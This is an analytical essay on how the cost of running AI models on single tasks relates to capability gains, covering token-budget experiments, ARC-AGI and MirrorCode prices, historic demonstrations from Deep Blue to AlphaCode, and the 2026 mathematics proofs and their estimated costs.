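A later experiment suggests that the advantage of long runs shrinks as they get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions by Elo, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in budget, because the best of 1,000 samples beats the best of another 100 with odds of ten to one. At small budgets, several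 agents improved faster than that, so they were making good use of what they had already tried. At larger budgets, each tenfold increase brought smaller gains, though all four systems were still improving at 100 million tokens.

### Why a large budget does not turn an old model into a new one

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often the model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens a success takes.

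Reach and reliability account for most of the progress. The team's estimates imply that, from the oldest model to the newest, reach rose by about 63 percentage points and reliability by 61 on FrontierMath. The corresponding gains were 25 and 15 points on TerminalBench, 19 and 22 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 4 and 10 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, reach rose more on the harder tasks.

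The savings in tokens were smaller and less consistent. A success took about a third fewer output tokens on TerminalBench and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, with no significant change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench was an exception, with tokens per success falling by half while reliability stayed the same.

AISI concludes that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains. This trend is clear on two of the five benchmarks here, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained more points from each tenfold increase in compute. The other three show little or no such trend, though six models is a small sample for detecting one. MIRI also found no consistent change in the gain per token when it compared models across release periods. It is safer to conclude that newer models plateau at higher scores on hard tasks where working longer helps.

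This limits how much a large budget on an existing model can show about later models. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. Someone who raised GPT-5's budget to 10 million tokens in August 2025 would therefore have seen little of what GPT-5.4 could do with the same budget the following March. Only 4 of the 12 FrontierMath problems and 39 of the 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam were within reach of all six models.

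The experiment does not rule out that GPT-5 could have solved more of those problems with thousands of times the budget, but extra inference can replace training only up to the older model's plateau. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a related limit on the size of problem a model can handle, and this limit grew as a power law with the number of parameters. The result of a record expenditure on today's model is therefore best read as a minimum for what the next model will do. Capability can jump when a new model arrives, even if the record expenditure does not increase.

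### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget also cuts off long tasks first. To find out how the required budget grows with task length, AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber-security tasks. For each one, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. This minimum excludes much of the waste in ordinary runs, so it is closer to what the task requires.

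The number of tokens needed grows roughly as a power of the time a person would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five times the tokens at an exponent of 0.7 and ten times at an exponent of 1. A 40-hour week of work would need between 13 and 40 times the tokens of a one-hour task.

These multiples fit poorly with AISI's rule of thumb, in which token use rises about a thousandfold from a minute's work to an hour's, and again from an hour's to a week's. That would imply an exponent well above 1. The two agree only if the rule's "thousands" and "millions" mean figures near the top of those ranges and its "billions" means a figure near the bottom. If an hour's work takes 3 million tokens, a forecaster would expect a week's work to take at most 120 million using the fitted exponents, but about 3 billion using the rule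 of thumb.

The method may also underestimate the exponent. It includes only tasks that some agent solved, so it omits long tasks that needed more tokens than any agent was allowed. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, and AISI expects that the minimum may shift as models improve.

If the exponent is at or below 1, tokens per hour of human work do not rise as tasks get longer. This would ease Ord's concern that progress on long tasks comes partly from disproportionate spending. It would also give a simple way to adjust a list of record expenditures for task length.

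### Rebuilding whole programs

The best evidence on tasks that take a person weeks comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version any number of times. The task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including some that the agent never sees.

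Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only one for a rarely used command, so the task is not strictly solved. The most expensive run Epoch AI describes cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. By comparison, many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

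According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, but even with a large budget, no model rebuilt any program in the largest category, which held the hardest tasks. These results give some support to Cunningham's view that agents do a task either cheaply or not at all. Even two weeks of an engineer's time at $50 an hour would cost $4,000, about sixteen times the cost of using Opus 4.7 on gotree.

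Other evidence, however, suggests that larger budgets would help. In Epoch AI's preliminary results from April 2026, agents were still making progress on harder programs when they reached their token limits, according to the announcement reproduced in *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). Epoch AI thought that Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language, with a larger budget. In the full benchmark, failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. But a partial score does not show how much passing the remaining tests would cost, because they may depend on the most difficult parts of the program.

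Most attempts in the MirrorCode paper had a budget of 1 billion tokens. The leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, on 15 medium and large programs. Its token budget is over 300 times the largest in AISI's five-benchmark experiment, but its time limit would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through. Leaderboard scores are not comparable with those in the paper, because the limits differ and the leaderboard leaves out the small programs.

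MirrorCode is a favourable case for large budgets because agents can check their work against the original program, which is an almost perfect verifier. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objected that most of the programs are collections of simple functions, which an agent can rebuild one at a time. Models have probably also seen the open-source originals in training. Epoch AI found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised, so memorisation alone does not explain the results. Success on MirrorCode is weaker evidence of how agents would perform on projects in which someone first has to decide what the software should do.

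### Where more inference does little or does harm

HealthBench is the clearest case of a benchmark on which larger budgets don't help, but the evidence is weaker than the 10-million-token cap suggests. Without feedback, every run ended before using up its budget because the model repeated its answer. The experiment therefore shows that models soon stopped changing their medical advice, but it doesn't show what they would achieve with millions of tokens of useful work. The models had no tools for looking things up or checking claims. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge, the judge or the scaffold could each explain the plateau.

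In a second example, *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict 330 real events from early 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. GPT-5.5 became more accurate with more reasoning effort at the lower settings, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it. Some events are hard to predict from the news, and more reasoning can't supply the missing facts.

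Long runs can also preserve mistakes. In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 was right about 25% of the time when it updated its forecasts over the simulated three months, and 31% when it started fresh on each question the day before the answer became known. The difference may partly come from giving each question separate attention. But the team also saw agents treat their own earlier notes as established fact, and agents that started from another model's poor forecasts never fully recovered. A fresh attempt avoids such errors, which is one reason to divide even a very large budget among separate attempts.

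AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The newest model may therefore be the wrong one to spend a large sum on for a given task, and if a record attempt with it fails, an older model might still succeed.

Most capability curves score a model on its best answer so far, so they can never fall, even if longer runs harm performance. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

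## What first demonstrations cost in games, puzzles and software

Experiments with token budgets cover a few recent models and fairly small sums, but famous first demonstrations provide a longer record. For each demonstration, it helps to know what the success cost, what people were spending on similar tasks at the time, and when a cheap system did as well. Companies disclose results more readily than costs, so several of the costs below are rough estimates and some are unknown.

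### Chess, Go and poker

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. *Deep Blue*, a paper by the machine's designers (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), describes a 30-node supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips. It examined an average of 126 million positions per second, or more than 20 billion in a three-minute move. The team built most of the program's chess knowledge by hand, so there was no large training run of the modern kind. The main expenses were hardware and years of engineering. IBM published no figure for the computing used in the six games, so the inference cost is unknown.

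A chess program on a home computer of the time examined perhaps a few hundred thousand positions per second. In December 2006, the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a PC that examined about 8 million positions per second. Three years later, Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone that examined fewer than 20,000. Deep Blue had examined about 6,000 times as many positions per second as the phone, so better software accounts for much of the fall in cost.

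These cheap successors played only chess. When o3, a general-purpose model, won a chess tournament between language models in August 2025, the former champion Magnus Carlsen put its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. A forecaster in 1997 would have been right to expect cheap superhuman chess within a decade, but would have waited more than 28 years for a cheap general system that played that well.

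Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks, so it had training costs as well as playing costs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Training its main networks took 50 graphics processors (GPUs) about four weeks, which would have cost roughly $30,000 at 2016 cloud prices of about $0.90 per GPU-hour. That excludes salaries and failed experiments. During play, the system used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, which would have cost a little over $200 an hour to rent, or about $1,000 for a long game.

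Most of that hardware added little strength. A single machine with eight GPUs had an Elo rating of 2,890, compared with 3,140 for the full system and 3,168 for a still larger one with 280 GPUs. Fan Hui was rated about 2,900, so one machine would have given him an even match. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 ran on 48 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), at an unknown cost. By May 2018, Facebook's ELF OpenGo was beating top professionals on a single GPU. Facebook had trained it on 2,000 GPUs, and this heavy use of compute in training reduced the compute needed to play.

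Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm produced two first demonstrations in poker, one expensive and one cheap. In January 2017, their program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that the project used about 25 million processor-core hours, including about 3 million for search during the match. At five cents per core-hour, the search would have cost about $150,000, or about $1.25 a hand.

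Pluribus, announced in July 2019, was the first program to beat professionals at six-player poker, a harder game than two-player poker. According to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, training it cost less than $150 in cloud computing, and it played on two processors. The saving came largely from a better search method, which looked only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. Tracking record spending on six-player poker would have given no warning of this result.

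### A million programs per problem

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, is an early example of using large amounts of inference on one written problem. It generated up to a million programs for a programming contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system ranked on average in the top 54% of contestants. On the team's validation problems, the largest model solved 21% with 1,000 programs per problem and 34% with a million, a gain of about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase.

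DeepMind gave no cost per problem, but it can be estimated. The largest model had 41 billion parameters, so if each program was about 500 tokens long, generating a million of them took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. On chips rented at $3 an hour, that would have cost $300 if the chips ran efficiently and $3,000 at a tenth of that efficiency. A single program from the same model would have cost well under a cent.

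DeepMind reported in December 2023 that AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 programs to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. The sample count had fallen 10,000-fold in 22 months, though the cost fell by less if the new model was larger. AlphaCode 2 was a specialised system. The first general model to match AlphaCode's estimated contest rating of 1,238 was probably OpenAI's o1-preview, which reached 1,258 in September 2024 and would have cost at most a few dollars per problem at list price. The lead time was about two years and seven months.

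### The Mathematical Olympiad

At the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof, which writes proofs that the Lean checker can verify, solved three others after people translated them into Lean's language. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three.

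AlphaProof spent much of that time generating variants of the problem and training itself on them. Changing the model's parameters during an attempt blurs the line between training and inference, but the cost counts here because it was spent on one stated task. DeepMind did not publish the cost of its contest attempts. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark runs that used up to about 500 TPU-days per problem. If the contest problems took as much computation, each would have cost around $12,000 to $48,000 at cloud prices of $1 to $4 per TPU-hour.

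A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Neither company disclosed how many attempts ran in parallel, so the cost is unknown and may have been higher than AlphaProof's or far lower.

Public models at ordinary settings were well behind. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, found that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 13 points even when it chose its best answer from 32. But within weeks, Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* that the same model solved five of the six problems when a scaffold made it repeatedly check and revise its proofs. Their first version gave small hints on two of them. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a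 model with public weights that also solved five, again with a great deal of inference. The secret systems were therefore only briefly ahead of what a determined outsider could do. It is less clear when such a result first cost only a few dollars, because these later demonstrations were also published without prices.

### ARC-AGI-1, from thousands of dollars to two cents

Of the cases in this section, ARC-AGI-1 has the best-documented prices. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI had an unreleased model, now called o3-preview, tested on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports scores of 76% with limited compute and 88% without the limit. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) lists 5% for GPT-4o and 32% for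 o1 at its high setting.

The high-compute run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using about 57 million tokens per puzzle. These figures are fairly certain, but the cost is much less so, because OpenAI never sold this model and its actual spending is unknown. At o1's list price of $60 per million output tokens, each puzzle would have cost about $3,400, close to the original estimate. ARC Prize later took the more expensive o1-pro as a better guide. At o1-pro's price of $600 per million tokens, the cost becomes $34,000, in line with the revised figure of about $30,000 in Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*. The same change raises the estimate for the limited run from about $20 a puzzle to $200, the figure in Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues,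 2026) uses a third figure for the high-compute run, $4,500 a puzzle.

Ordinary runs cost far less than first demonstrations. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* shows that in mid-2025 most models cost between a fraction of a cent and $2 per puzzle, and o3-pro cost under $8 a puzzle on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The table below shows how the price of scoring at or near o3-preview's level changed over time. The November 2025 price is a guess from the forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The next two prices come from Vahdati and colleagues, and the last comes from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026).

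| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, high compute | 88% | $3,000–34,000 (estimates) |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 |

Between the first row and the last, the cost fell by a factor of 150,000 if the first run cost $3,000 a puzzle, or 1.5 million if it cost $30,000. Over 19 months, that is roughly 1,600-fold to 6,900-fold a year. The lead time depends on what counts as an ordinary budget. It was about 14 months for a budget of $3, which Ord gave as the price of a person's work. The expensive run correctly previewed what would become possible on that budget, but Ord badly misjudged the timing, having expected it to take five years.

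The fall in cost looks less extraordinary given how little the high-compute setting improved the score. It used 172 times as much inference as the limited setting and gained 12 percentage points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in inference, so Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in cost by December 2025 to less parallel sampling. The limited run, which scored 76% for $20 to $200, is a fairer starting point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 eleven months later. That is a fall of roughly 60-fold to 700-fold a year, which is within the 9-fold to 900-fold range measured on other benchmarks.

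Some of the decline may also be specific to these puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and later models have had more chances to learn from public examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, warn of "new forms of benchmark contamination" even when the test puzzles stay private. If developers trained on similar puzzles, a price of two cents here would be a poor guide to the price of equally hard reasoning on other tasks.

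The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less compute available, and it scored only 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium in ARC Prize's tests. For most of 2025, customers couldn't buy a model called o3 that matched the December result. By 20 November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best models had reached 98.5%, and even the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B had scored 87.5%.

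ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That rule is reasonable for comparing products but awkward for tracking record spending, because a chart of the leaderboard would miss the first demonstrations.

### Puzzles that cheap systems solved first, or expensive runs failed to solve

Cheap systems led at the lower scores on ARC-AGI-1. In the 2024 competition, which tightly limited computing, a team called MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private puzzles, more than the roughly 50% that o1 Pro scored on a different hidden set. Chollet and colleagues describe two still smaller systems, one of which had 7 million parameters and scored 45%. The other had only 76,000 parameters. It started from random parameters on each puzzle, trained for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and solved 20% of the evaluation set. Electricity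 for each attempt would have cost a few cents at most. Both small systems were specialised, and their designers had found an efficient method, so their low cost is weak evidence of what a general model would have needed.

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, high scores were again expensive at first and then became cheap, though the sums were smaller. In late 2025, ARC Prize verified a scaffold from the company Poetiq that had Gemini 3 Pro refine its solutions repeatedly. It raised the model's score from 31% at $0.81 per puzzle to 54% at $31. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% at $13.62. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for $0.04, less than 1/700 of what Poetiq's lower score had cost at most ten months earlier.

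The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 did not fit this pattern. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. The rise came with a new model and a better scaffold, and the most expensive runs scored lowest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives costs for the whole semi-private set. With the standard scaffold, the model scored 35.2% for about $50,000 with reasoning turned off, and 62.7% for $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting. With a scaffold that kept the model's earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% for $19,000. This is probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves, and each move costs money.

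No small model has succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 yet. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 2.82%. The first success was only three months ago, so the delay is not yet long.

### A C compiler for $20,000

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. At list prices, this cost just under $20,000. The compiler, about 100,000 lines of code, could compile a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

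The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put much effort into the tests that guided them. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault while compiling Linux, Carlini had an established compiler, GCC, build most of the files, so that each agent could find and fix a different fault. This labour should be counted in addition to the $20,000. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with its optimisations turned off.

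The run cost at least 2,000 times the $1 to $10 per task that software benchmarks usually allow. A few months earlier, money alone would probably not have produced this compiler. Carlini reports that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could build one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real projects. No documented run has repeated the whole result at an ordinary price, so the lead time is unknown. If the cost falls five- to tenfold a year, the same compiler should cost $200 some time in 2028. At the rates seen on ARC-AGI, it would already cost that little. Repeating the experiment with a current small model could settle whether it does, though the published code may be in that model's training data.

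### The record so far

In this section, a case supports the expensive-first pattern if the first success cost at least ten times as much as an ordinary attempt at the time and a much cheaper system later did about as well.

| First demonstration | Inference cost | Ordinary attempt then | Cheap match | Lead time | Expensive first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, May 1997 | Unknown | A home PC | Deep Fritz on a PC, 2006 | 9.6 years | Yes |
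| AlphaGo, March 2016 | Unknown; earlier version about $1,000 a game (estimate) | A home PC | ELF OpenGo on one GPU, 2018 | 2 years | Yes |
| Libratus, January 2017 | About $150,000 for the match (estimate) | A home PC | Pluribus, 2019, in a harder game | 2.5 years | Yes |
| Pluribus, July 2019 | Unknown but small; training under $150 | A home PC | Cheap from the start | None | No |
| AlphaCode, February 2022 | $300–3,000 a problem (estimate) | Under a cent | o1-preview, 2024 | 2.6 years | Yes |
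| AlphaProof, July 2024 | $12,000–48,000 a problem (estimate) | Unknown | No priced match | Unknown | Undecided |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Public model with scaffold, within weeks; cost unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | $3,000–34,000 a puzzle (estimates) | Under $10 | Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | 1.2 years | Yes |
| 54% on ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | $31 a puzzle | $0.81 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 2026 | Under 10 months | Yes |
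| C compiler, February 2026 | $20,000 | $1–10 | Unknown | Unknown | Undecided |
| GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | $19,000 for the whole set | Unknown | None yet | Unknown | No |

Six of the eleven cases support the pattern, two go against it and three are undecided. The six are not a fair sample, since two come from the same family of puzzles and expensive successes attract more attention than expensive failures. Their lead times range from under ten months to almost ten years, so even when a cheap success followed an expensive one, the cost of the first gave little indication of how long the second would take.

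## The 2026 mathematics results: spending and model progress

Until autumn 2026, the most anyone was known to have spent running a general AI model on one task was tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI then spent several million dollars solving a single mathematics problem. A month later, it released hundreds more results that had cost perhaps $100 to $1,000 each. Together, these results provide a natural but poorly controlled test of whether new capabilities come from bigger budgets or better models.

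### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is to determine whether the smooth motion of a three-dimensional fluid can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem includes a version with such a force, but Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof qualifies for the prize only through a controversial loophole.

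OpenAI had been training the model behind the proof since 28 August. On 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they ran the new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. They divided the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

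The agents first succeeded on a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that such a fluid can break down with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. During the run, the staff also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

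A group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model that OpenAI already sold, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the whole 88 hours, each would have written an average of 13 million tokens, or 41 a second. AISI allowed 10 million tokens for a single run on FrontierMath, so the Navier–Stokes run was extreme far more for the number of agents than for how much each one wrote.

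### From tokens to dollars

The software developer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. That implies $50 per million tokens, which gives for Navier–Stokes alone

130,000 million-token units × $50 = $6.5 million.

OpenAI's own statements are compatible with this. Its executives told reporters that solving the problem had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. The newsletter AINews gave a much higher figure of more than $40 million for the 130 billion tokens, according to AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity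 find in 88 hours using Astra-next*.

Part of the disagreement may come from the price per token. The internal model was not on sale, so Willison used the price of a weaker one. A larger model would cost more to run, but a public price normally includes a profit margin that OpenAI doesn't pay itself. AINews's figure is equivalent to more than $300 per million output tokens, six times Astra's price.

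Willison's calculation leaves out the text that the agents read, which could also explain much of the gap. In Carlini's C compiler project, agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote. At that ratio, the Navier–Stokes agents would have read about 1.9 trillion tokens, and charging $18 per million for these would bring the total to $40 million. That figure looks high because developers usually charge far less for text that a model has already processed, but $6.5 million is probably too low as a list-price cost because it includes no charge for reading.

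Single-task spending should also include the Euler run, since its proof became part of the Navier–Stokes prompts. OpenAI gave no token count for that run. At the Navier–Stokes average of roughly 150,000 tokens per agent-hour, 100 agents working for 50 hours would have written about 740 million tokens, worth $37,000. If the 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents were active for only half of the 88 hours, the average rate doubles and the Euler run comes to $74,000. Either way, it adds about 1% to the total.

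The remaining 170 billion tokens, worth about $8.5 million at the same price, went to Euler and to problems on which OpenAI reported no comparable success. Those attempts are weak evidence that the agents could not have solved the other Millennium problems, because the staff cut them short to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The successful attempt shows that $6.5 million was enough once, but not that this much was needed. A tenth of the agents might also have found the proof, and OpenAI has described no smaller run on the same problem.

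### Cheap results came first

In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit-distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements similar to a square grid were close to the best possible. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how the model got more such pairs by building a highly symmetrical grid in a higher-dimensional space and mapping it back onto the plane.

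As Brown said, the model needed only a low budget. OpenAI later published a chart of its success rates, making this the only result of the year for which the effect of the budget is on record. It is less clear how many other problems OpenAI tried. A company statement in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions only "a collection of Erdős problems", which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

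The same article contrasts this with October 2025, when an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. In fact, the model had only found solutions already in the literature.

Around 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten mathematics problems. OpenAI said the main result on each had not advanced for at least a decade. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt calling the results "a big deal". Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem, at the prices of its existing model GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* gives roughly $2,000 for "successful solution tokens", which could also mean the total for all ten problems.

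Both figures cover only successful attempts. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it spent that much on each of 100 problems and solved ten, the cost per solution was $20,000.

These cheap successes came five weeks before the record expenditure, so the August announcement was the earlier sign that AI could solve old research problems. The timing of the record also depended a good deal on chance, since OpenAI launched the run because of a rumour. Willison suggested that merely knowing of an unpublished solution might now lead companies to spend millions to publish one first.

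### Hundreds of results from single agents

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers from its internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to a Scientific American report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

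Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated that the three hours amounted to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000, per result. By their count, OpenAI reported full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. When they wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

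The success rate was therefore 9% counting every family, or about 6% (234 of 4,000) counting only full solutions. If each of the 4,000 attempts, including the failures, used as much inference as an average success, the whole project cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result and $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. The true cost may be higher, since failing agents may work longer than those that find an answer. Even so, the entire project may have cost less than the Navier–Stokes proof.

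Many of these were important problems. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for a wide range of optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on that conjecture for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights several other results, including a proof that random choices give no extra power to algorithms with very little memory, a question to which a whole group of researchers had devoted themselves. Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

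The average limits how much any single result could have cost. If it covers all 372 results, they used about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total. Even if one result had used all of those hours, it would have cost at most $372,000 at the upper conversion, less than 6% of the Navier–Stokes estimate.

That average may not apply to one result. The zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, states that all the zeros still in question lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, the first time anyone had excluded a strip of constant width. OpenAI said that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues inferred that it needed far more than three hours.

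### Was any later run larger?

No later run with a disclosed token count is known to be larger than the Navier–Stokes run, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could plausibly have used more tokens. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November after working with Claude, and volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library confirmed it. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) specifies that the Claude models were internal.

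Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) criticises Alpöge for not saying how much computing the proof took. The finished work contains 17.4 million lines of Lean, and there is an unpublished draft of more than 250,000 pages. The blogger had recently spent $1,300 on subscriptions and extra usage for a much smaller result, and guessed that Alpöge had used at least 1,000 times as much computation. If cost rose in proportion, the proof would have cost at least $1.3 million.

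For another rough comparison, the agents that built the C compiler wrote about 1,400 tokens for every line of the finished program. At the same rate, the Riemann proof's 17.4 million lines would take about 24 billion tokens, or $1.2 million at GPT-6 Astra's price. The two estimates agree mostly by luck, as writing proofs differs from writing a compiler and either figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the Riemann proof took more than about five times as many tokens per line as the compiler, it used more tokens than Navier–Stokes did.

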